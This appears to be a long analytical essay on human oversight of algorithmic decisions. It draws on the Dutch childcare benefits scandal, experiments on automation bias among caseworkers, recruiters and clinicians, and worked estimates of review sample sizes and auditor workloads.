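The Dutch benefits service, then part of the tax authority, had a tool much like the imaginary one. From April 2013 to November 2019, its risk classification model scored new claims and changes to claims for rent and childcare benefits each month. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past claims. Several dozen risk factors could add points to a claim, and the claims with the highest totals went to civil servants for review.

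Applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. Low incomes also raised the score from at least March 2016, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

The model selected claims for review but did not decide anyone's entitlement. A civil servant checked each selected claim against the law, so the process formally had a human in the loop. But Amnesty reports that the reviewers received no information about why a claim had a high score, so they did not know whether the applicant's nationality had contributed to it.

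They also worked under harsh rules that let the authority reclaim everything and stop future payments over a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own share. The poorest families owed the most because the benefit covered up to 96% of their costs. When parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a second label, for intent or gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority was also under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. Some families lost their homes or broke up under the strain, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

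The benefits service later examined the reviewers' work in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected nearly 93,000 claims, and 60–70% of them ended with the benefit reduced or stopped. Staff compared the handling of 1,200 of these claims with that of 1,200 selected in other ways, and found no sign that reviewers were harsher on the model's selections. One of the two comparison groups, the one for rent benefit, turned out to be unsuitable.

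Both kinds of review appeared poor in the sample. Among the childcare claims the model selected, 221 people did not fully answer a request for information, and only 71 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group, 14 of 197 did. In some procedures, the service stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait for the deadline.

The service gave the label for intent or gross negligence to about 12% of the childcare claims that the model selected, but to fewer than 1% of the rent claims it selected. The service thinks this may be because, at times, any debt above a set amount led directly to the label. If so, a reviewer would have set off the same penalties whether they understood the model's score perfectly or ignored it.

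Among people in the childcare sample whose claims the model had selected, 67 objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. The courts were a weaker protection. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the Dutch data protection authority accused the country's highest court of discrimination for upholding judgments against victims. DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports a parliamentary committee's finding that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the scandal.

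Amnesty acknowledges that the model caused only part of the harm. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, officials have recognised about 5,500 as victims of the wider affair, which affected tens of thousands of parents. The total number of victims is uncertain. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a Dutch newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 parents received compensation without being real victims.

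The affair is strong evidence for Green's view that a human reviewer does not make a system acceptable. It is weaker evidence that people defer to machines, because the reviewers may have judged each file for themselves and still done great damage by following the rules. The public justification Green proposes might have helped more than better reviewers, because the authority did not assess the risks to human rights before it used the model, and a published list of risk factors would have shown from the start that citizenship was one of them.

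### The same argument applied to audits

An audit can give false assurance in much the same way. The Dutch study examined only whether one kind of review was harsher than another, and it included an explicit caveat that it did not assess whether the decisions were right. A minister who quoted only its main finding could make the model sound harmless. A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 badge may think somebody has tested the product.

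The audited organisation often influences the criteria it is audited against too. A provider can pick a fairness measure on which its system does well, as the dispute over COMPAS suggests. An auditor who checks a company against the company's own policies can truthfully report full compliance even if those policies are weak.

A company can then use the finding to protect itself. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* (2026), an opinion post on a European Commission forum, describes a company that gives a regulator a clean compliance report as evidence of due diligence. The regulator accepts the report although nobody has verified its claims. The post compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the rated organisations supplied much of the information and regulators relied on the ratings instead of their own judgment.

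The mechanism is plausible, but the post has no data on how common it is. Its sweeping conclusion about human review rests largely on one example, in which lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell filed briefs that cited cases an AI had made up. This shows that careful professionals can miss errors, but it doesn't show that every review will miss them.

The obvious remedies resemble Green's. Someone other than the audited organisation should set the audit criteria, the audit report should list what the auditor did not examine, and a certificate should not excuse an institution that had reason to suspect a fault.

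### The case for keeping imperfect checks

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still want to keep it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, acknowledge that overseers may trust a system too much and lack time or knowledge, but say the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least for a regulator. They also defend oversight for reasons other than catching errors, since the law can hold a person liable but not an AI system, and a person can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. For example, a caseworker can forgive a late form after learning that the claimant was in hospital.

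The strength of this reply depends on what the reviewed tool is compared with. Suppose the housing-benefit tool would wrongly stop 100 payments a month by itself, and caseworkers catch 30 of these errors. Once the tool is in use, their review is clearly worth having. But suppose the old procedure wrongly stopped only 50 payments a month, and the agency won approval for the tool by promising human review. Claimants are then worse off, because 70 payments are wrongly stopped instead of 50. Green's argument depends on such cases being common. *Loomis* and the other examples show that they are possible, but Green does not estimate how many systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of oversight.

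Unaided officials are biased as well. In the Dutch affair, civil servants responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality by investigating all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, whom they found by searching a database, without the risk model. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. The finding that judges' overrides often make outcomes worse could be a reason to let them override less. Green accepts this argument for decisions that need little discretion, but not for sentencing.

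A strict burden of proof can also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. If a tool could find people who are entitled to housing benefit but have never applied, every month of experiments and hearings would cost them rent money. A small municipality may have too few caseworkers for a trial to give a clear result. The existing procedure doesn't have to meet the same standard, however badly it works. Green answers that the burden would apply only to high-stakes uses, that early experiments can be quick, and that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still reform its procedure in other ways. These answers only partly address the harm caused by delay.

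Some oversight jobs are also harder than others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails, spotting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the person or the system would alone. People may fail at the third and still manage the first. But even taking over requires time to react. According to The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018 alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for almost 20 minutes.

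### What evidence can settle

Whether caseworkers can catch a particular tool's errors is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the task, the screen and the workload. Green treats the best achievable level of oversight as an open question. Whether oversight rules make institutions more willing to adopt bad systems is also an empirical question. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that oversight under the AI Act should help to build trust and so encourage adoption. That is a benefit if the oversight works, but Green fears that oversight will encourage trust and adoption even when it does not work.

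Other parts of the argument are moral. Researchers can count how often agencies discipline front-line staff compared with leaders, but they cannot determine who deserves it by counting. Someone who thinks the police should never scan faces in public has no reason to change their mind even if the operators become excellent. Green warns that better oversight would make such systems harder to oppose.

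The burden of proof involves both empirical and ethical questions. A trial can estimate how many claimants a tool would help and how many it would harm, but it can't establish whether an agency may expose some claimants to that harm, without their consent, so that others get help sooner.

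## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A caseworker who checks a tool's recommendations can mistakenly approve a wrong one or override a correct one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, counts these mistakes separately. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the caseworker overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the caseworker overrides.

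Suppose the housing-benefit tool recommends whether to stop each of 1,000 payments and is wrong about 50 of them. Two caseworkers review the same files.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 200 | 40 |
| Hits, out of 50 wrong recommendations | 10 | 35 |
| False alarms, out of 950 right recommendations | 190 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 230 | 20 |

A overrides 20% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, which is no better than picking files at random. A's reviews increase the agency's wrong decisions from 50, the number it would make without any review, to 230. A manager who looked only at override rates might still think A was the more vigilant reviewer.

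Psychologists summarise the ability to tell right from wrong as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A's d′ is zero and B's is about 3.1. If a manager only urges A to override more often, both rates will rise and d′ will stay at zero.

Whether review reduces the total number of errors also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, review helps only when:

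hit rate × p > false alarm rate × (1 − p)

If 5% of a tool's recommendations are wrong and a caseworker catches 60% of those errors, the caseworker must wrongly reject fewer than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations to reduce the total number of errors. If the tool improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, that limit drops to about 0.6%, so reviewers have more difficulty reducing errors when the tool is better. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency could give more weight to wrongly stopping someone's rent money than to overpaying.

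### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

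To get applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. The same people played a game in which they borrowed a small amount of money, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

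Each of the 1,411 professionals made 12 choices between pairs of applicants and earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. Everyone with AI could see how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

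Despite this warning, people followed the generic system as often as the fair one, though they did not follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, and those with AI earned no more than those without.

The AI's advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this bias disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. Germans tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italians tended to say they preferred Italians. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias in their choices, and the generic system led to discrimination against Italians.

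Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Low compliance supports this, but the shift against women shows that a discriminatory system can do harm even when people mostly decide for themselves. A small influence on each decision adds up over more than 11,000 choices. People's own prejudices influenced their choices about as much with the AI as without it.

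The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's softer qualities. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Oversight rules rely on such people to resist a discriminatory tool, but some may not see that as part of their job.

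The experiment was artificial, since each applicant was described by only six characteristics and only a few euros were at stake. The generic models also predicted performance better than the fair ones, so a professional who refused to discriminate could lose money. Real employers and lenders can face the same conflict.

### Biased advice about job applicants

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online, none of them professional recruiters, to screen applicants for 16 jobs. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified: two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

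Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI had about as much racial bias as the researchers had measured in real models, participants' choices matched its bias so closely that the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI recommended only one racial group, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. Participants followed the AI's bias whether it favoured white or non-white candidates.

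*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that participants who said the AI's hiring recommendations were poor still changed their choices. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones than when they had no AI. Wilson concludes that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious.

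Differences in the task probably explain much of the gap between these results and the Italian and German ones. The four main candidates in Washington were equally good, so following the advice was an easy way to break a tie. The European professionals were comparing applicants who differed, and they had money at stake. Some Washington participants were also not trying very hard. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, although the AI never recommended him, and the researchers excluded those rounds.

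A reviewer who picks two white men from a group of equally qualified candidates has not clearly made a mistake in that round. The discrimination shows up only across many rounds, but each participant saw the most biased AI just once.

Longer exposure to a biased AI did not make people much better at noticing the bias. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants assessed 20 pairs of job candidates without AI, 20 with an AI that consistently favoured one gender, and 20 more without AI. They followed the AI's recommendation 70% of the time when candidates had comparable qualifications, and only 8 of 294 detected the gender bias. Those who had seen recommendations without explanations continued to favour the same gender as the AI after it was removed. If caseworkers are affected in the same way, an agency cannot treat their unaided judgment as an independent check on a tool they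 have used for months.

### Doctors who receive wrong diagnoses

Hits and false alarms are easier to count in medical studies because a scan usually has a right answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover trial of 40 clinicians as an example of the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing in practice. The clinicians checked 200 scans for a torn knee ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

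The trial's other results are much more favourable than that figure. Over 8,000 readings, the AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times and misled a clinician who had been right without it 132 times. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, so the two did better together than either did alone. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong and were wrong in fewer than 1% of those where it was right, so their review was useful by the formula above.

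Before the trial, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely. The AI still sometimes misled even the specialists. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them, so an institution cannot learn from its reviewers' own accounts whether AI errors mislead them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. The 27 radiologists assigned each scan to a category on a standard scale after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

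| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these scans wrong. The results may differ from those of the knee trial because choosing between neighbouring categories takes more judgment than deciding whether a ligament has torn, so a suggestion can sway the reader more easily. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's ability and the means of intervening.

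The knee trial's result was also better than usual. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Gaube and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks, though the knee trial shows that combining the two doesn't always hurt in such cases.

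The experiments in that meta-analysis predate the current generation of models. Later work includes trials of doctors using recent language models and records of what reviewers do once a tool is part of their daily work. Some of the trials test ways to help people notice bad advice.

### Override rates in daily work

The most informative recent records come from a large hospital system that introduced AI to flag pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They cover more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. The share of positive findings they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

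Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The agreement rate is consistent with radiologists learning when the AI was reliable, but also with them checking less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless they were reading very different scans, some were overriding the AI too often or others not often enough.

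When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of these overrides may have been false alarms, although treatment could have dissolved some of the clots.

Evidence from courts and banks also suggests that frequent overrides do not guarantee good decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or systematically favoured already advantaged groups.

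Both papers also report that a minority of people outperform the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* explains that some lenders can recognise applicants about whom the model has too little data. An institution would like to give these people the power to override the algorithm, but nobody has worked out how to identify them in advance.

High agreement is equally hard to interpret. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the clinicians who reviewed the system's recommendations usually agreed with them. Most of the renewals may well have been right, but the clinicians' agreement is weak evidence of that unless we also know how often they would have noticed a wrong one.

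### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system did not prompt them. In the housing-benefit agency, a caseworker might stop a valid payment because the tool recommended it, or miss an obvious mistake in a claim the tool had not flagged. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that automation bias is quite common in medical decisions, both in experiments and in practice, and that institutions can reduce it but not reliably remove it. Heavy workloads, complex tasks, tight time limits and trust in the system all make it more likely.

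Reviewers trust a tool more when it rarely makes errors. A caseworker whose tool is wrong once in 100 claims may go a whole morning without seeing an error, and has little reason to read each file closely. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that people become less able to oversee a system when it works well. Regulators and clients cannot observe this ability directly, so they check whether the institution assigned and trained someone to oversee the system, which Bauer considers a poor measure.

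Most experiments are a poor test of how well reviewers catch rare errors, because researchers need plenty of errors to get results from a small number of participants. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Reviewers who rarely see an error might catch a smaller share than the participants did. But an error in real work can lead to a complaint or an injury, which may make reviewers more careful than they are in a laboratory.

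Reviewers who notice an error can come to trust the tool too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts even when it still outperformed the available human. It also cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

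Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen before making a judgment, can affect even a reviewer who reads the whole file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's score and adopted the model's pattern. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. A caseworker who sees a fraud score of 87 out of 100 before opening a file may find an ordinary gap in the paperwork suspicious.

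*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the loss of skill Mitchell and colleagues warn about is also a considerable concern in the medical literature. If caseworkers lose skill in this way, an agency that tests them in a tool's first month could get a much better result than it would two years later.

### What improves review

Several experiments on AI explanations have had mixed results. A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased imaging model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine points with them. Explanations therefore did little to protect clinicians from bad advice, though accuracy rose by more than four points when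 a standard model's predictions came with explanations. The Italian and German professionals also had explanations, and they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

The type of explanation seems to matter. Kuhl and Bush gave some participants counterfactual explanations, such as that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. In the final phase, without AI, these participants showed the opposite gender bias to the AI's instead of the same one, which isn't clearly an improvement. But Kuhl and Bush also cite a clinical study in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with scores showing which features mattered most.

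The evidence is more promising for telling reviewers how reliable each piece of advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

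The trial was small, so the true benefit could be minor. It also used an overall reasoning score, which does not separate errors caught from false alarms. The cues help only if the other models can recognise the first model's errors.

A more drastic option is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee trial found a range of AI outputs where a wrong diagnosis was more likely to mislead clinicians than a right one was to correct them. By recombining the clinicians' existing answers, they estimated that hiding the AI's diagnoses in this range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test this in a trial. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further by using a second model to decide which predictions to hide. They found that this can improve the combined performance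 of people and AI, and were particularly concerned with patient groups for whom predictions are less accurate.

Training alone seems insufficient. Patel, who writes a newsletter on health care innovation, describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to spot errors. Half then received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other half received suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases. Patel reports that the training did not prevent automation bias. All 44 physicians had the training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. In the Washington experiment, choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

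The case for making reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice is so far mainly indirect. In the knee trial, when the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had diagnosed correctly alone, the clinician's final answer was wrong about a quarter of the time. A clinician who had written down a diagnosis first would at least have noticed the conflict. The institution would also have a record of every answer the advice changed. But writing down a decision first takes time that the AI was supposed to save, and none of the experiments above tested whether it reduces errors in daily work.

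The Italian and German professionals felt they lacked feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. For most housing-benefit claims, the right answer becomes known late or never. Managers can avoid this problem by seeding errors, which means slipping recommendations they know are wrong into the ordinary queue. The agency can then tell a caseworker the same day whether they caught one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a version of this for training. The proposal is sensible, but the experiments above used seeded errors to measure reviewers and did not test whether encountering them regularly keeps people alert.

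What is known about the causes of automation bias gives some support for limiting reviewers' workload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops collected participants' impressions and did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so an agency should be cautious about letting caseworkers skip files.

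Finally, reviewers may recognise an error and still not feel free to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI should not harm a reviewer's career, even where managers measure how many cases people finish. The interviews in Italy and Germany suggest why this matters, but they do not show that adopting the recommendation would change behaviour. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. Protection from penalties would help with the power to intervene and perhaps with motivation, but a caseworker too tired to concentrate would still miss errors.

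### A test an institution could run

EDPS (2025), guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines effective oversight as human involvement that tangibly improves outcomes. The housing-benefit agency could test its caseworkers against that standard.

1. Collect closed claims and have a panel of experienced caseworkers decide each one without seeing the tool's recommendation. The panel's decisions serve as the right answers.
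2. Mix these claims into the normal queue over several months, with the names and dates changed. Caseworkers should know that test claims exist but not which ones they are, and the system must prevent test claims from triggering real letters or payments.
3. Send a random sample of the same claims to other caseworkers without the tool's recommendation.
4. Count the hits, the false alarms and the wrong decisions that remain after review, both overall and for groups such as disabled claimants.

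The agency does not need to test the tool separately, because it already knows what the tool recommended for each test claim. It needs about 100 wrong recommendations to estimate the hit rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, that takes 5,000 claims. A small agency could include a higher share of errors, but its caseworkers might then be more alert than usual. It could instead pool results with other agencies that use the same tool in a similar way.

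Review helps if it leaves fewer wrong decisions than the tool would have made alone. Suppose the tool is wrong on 100 of the 5,000 claims, and caseworkers catch 60 of these errors and miss 40. If they also overturn 30 correct recommendations, 70 decisions are wrong, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. If they overturn 45, 85 are wrong, and the agency would need more data to be confident that review helps. If they overturn 80, 120 are wrong, so review does harm even though caseworkers still catch 60% of the tool's errors.

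The agency should also compare the error rate after review with the caseworkers' error rate in step 3, because review can improve on the tool alone and still leave claimants worse off than with no tool. It should repeat the test after major updates and at least once a year, since the tool, the claims and the caseworkers' attention can all change.

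## How many reviewers and auditors the work would take

An agency that has shown its caseworkers can catch a tool's errors still has to employ enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the housing-benefit tool makes one million decisions a year, a caseworker needs five minutes to review each one, and a full-time employee has 1,600 hours a year for the work after holidays, training and sickness.

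- 1,000,000 decisions × 5 minutes = 5,000,000 minutes, or about 83,000 hours
- 83,000 hours ÷ 1,600 hours = about 52 full-time reviewers

A national agency could probably hire the 52 reviewers needed at five minutes per file, but that is little time for a file that contains a tenancy agreement and three months of bank statements. At 30 minutes per file, the agency would need about 313 reviewers, and managers might question whether the tool was worth buying.

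The agency can reduce the work by choosing which decisions to review. If 5% of decisions stop or cut a payment (another illustrative figure), about ten caseworkers would be enough to spend 20 minutes on each of those. Everyone who was about to lose money would get a fairly careful review. The other 950,000 decisions would get no review, so some people would receive too much and later face an unexpected debt.

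A random 1% sample takes even less work. Reviewing 10,000 decisions at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, or half a post.

### What a sample can find

If a share p of the tool's decisions are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the agency needs a sample large enough to bring that second figure down to 5%:

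n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The error rates, the reviewers' accuracy and the size of the group in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Cases to review | Hours, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of decisions are wrong | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% are wrong | 2,995 | 250 |
| 1% are wrong, but reviewers notice only half the errors | 598 | 50 |
| 1% are wrong in a group that makes up 2% of cases, with random draws from all cases | About 14,950 | 1,246 |
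| The same group, with draws from that group only | 299 | 25 |

The sample size needed barely depends on the total number of decisions. A sample of 299 works about as well for ten million decisions as for 100,000, so sampling can keep up with adoption when case-by-case review cannot. But rare errors require larger samples, as do errors that reviewers tend to miss. If reviewers notice only half the errors, a 1% error rate looks to them like 0.5%.

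Having too few cases from a small group is the easiest problem to solve. If an agency's records show which claimants are disabled, it can sample them separately to learn how the tool treats them, instead of waiting for enough of them to appear by chance. This is called stratified sampling.

An agency that sees one error still does not know how common errors are. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose high-risk advice chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day. Staff reviewed 50 of them, or 0.4%, which the researchers' compliance software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. By the formula above, 59 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at a 5% error rate, so 50 was nearly enough for that purpose. Estimating the error rate to within five percentage points can take up to 385 answers. To judge whether a sample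 is adequate, we therefore need to know how many cases it contains and what the institution wants to learn from them, not just the percentage reviewed.

Reviewing a sample of decisions does not protect people whose cases are left out of it. If 1% of the million housing-benefit decisions are wrong, there are 10,000 errors. A random 1% sample will contain about 100 of them, and reviewers who notice half will correct about 50. The other 9,950 people will have to appeal, or wait until the agency works out what is wrong with the tool and reopens old cases. An agency that promises human oversight to each claimant cannot keep that promise by sampling, although sampling may be the best way to find out whether it should use the tool at all.

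### Auditing ten thousand systems

Auditors examine whole systems, so their workload depends on the number of systems, not the number of decisions. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 institutions each use ten high-impact systems and that auditing one system takes 200 hours.

- 1,000 institutions × 10 systems × 200 hours = 2,000,000 hours
- 2,000,000 hours ÷ 1,600 hours = 1,250 full-time auditors

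But many institutions buy the same products. Suppose all 10,000 systems are copies of 50 vendor products. Auditors examine each product once, for 400 hours, and then someone spends 40 hours checking each copy where it is in use.

- 50 products × 400 hours = 20,000 hours
- 10,000 local checks × 40 hours = 400,000 hours
- 420,000 hours ÷ 1,600 hours = about 263 full-time auditors

Sharing audits cuts the workforce by almost four-fifths. About 95% of the remaining hours go to local checks, so the number of people needed depends heavily on how long each local check takes and very little on how thoroughly auditors examine the products.

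| Change to one illustrative input | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|
| No change | 263 |
| Each product audit takes 800 hours instead of 400 | 275 |
| There are 100 products instead of 50 | 275 |
| Each local check takes 20 hours instead of 40 | 138 |
| Each local check takes 80 hours | 513 |
| Each institution has 20 systems instead of ten | 513 |
| Everything happens twice a year | 525 |
| Half the systems are one-offs that need 200 hours each | 763 |

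If local checks took 198 hours, sharing would save nothing. Most of the saving would also disappear if half the systems were unique to one institution, perhaps because institutions had built their own or heavily altered a product.

Outside auditors do not have to do all the local checks. Ten checks of 40 hours each would take 400 hours a year, or a quarter of a post, at each institution. On these figures, about 13 outside auditors could examine all 50 products while each institution checked its own copies. This would combine the first two views of how to audit high-impact AI. A small municipality would struggle to recruit someone for a quarter of a post, but four neighbouring municipalities could share one person. Like internal auditors, the checker would still need to be independent of managers.

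### What real audits take

The 200-hour figure is invented. Published figures for real audits range from a few days to most of a year's work for one person, and they cover very different things.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the shorter audits. The accounting firm Sensiba publishes a table of audit times, attributed to ISO/IEC 42006, that runs from 3.5 auditor days for an organisation that only uses AI and has up to ten people working with it to 17.5 days for one with several roles and as many as 175 such people. Yearly surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. At 3.5 eight-hour days each, about 18 auditors could certify all 1,000 institutions in a year. They would examine management systems, though, and would not find out how often any tool was wrong.

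New York City's rules on hiring tools have created a market for another short audit. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) advertises an annual audit for $1,950 per tool. At $150 an hour, that pays for 13 hours of work.

Paul and Nandy provide a rare count of the hours needed to audit a single high-risk system. A team of lawyers and engineers spent 72 hours auditing the advice chatbot by hand and confirmed eight problems. The researchers' software found the same eight with 18 hours of human work, including 14 spent reviewing the failures it flagged. Auditing all 10,000 systems would take 450 auditors at 72 hours per system, or 113 at 18 hours. The saving is probably smaller, because the 18 hours do not appear to include writing the software's 43 checks. The researchers were also testing their own product, and they tested it on only two systems.

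The same case shows why one audit a year may not be enough. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library of reference documents every week. Over three rebuilds, the share of domain questions the chatbot answered with made-up information rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, even though the model had not changed. Rerunning automated checks after every rebuild would cost little, but repeating 72 hours of expert work each time would be expensive.

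For audits of whole companies, California has published a detailed estimate. It concerns cybersecurity audits, which are comparable in that an independent auditor works through a fixed list of components. CPPA (2024), the state's privacy regulator, relied on industry experts to estimate the cost of its proposed rules:

| Company's annual revenue | Companies covered | Hours per audit | Cost per audit |
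|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 18,409 | 750 | $56,250 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 6,195 | 1,000 | $150,000 |
| Over $1 billion | 563 | 1,250 | $362,500 |

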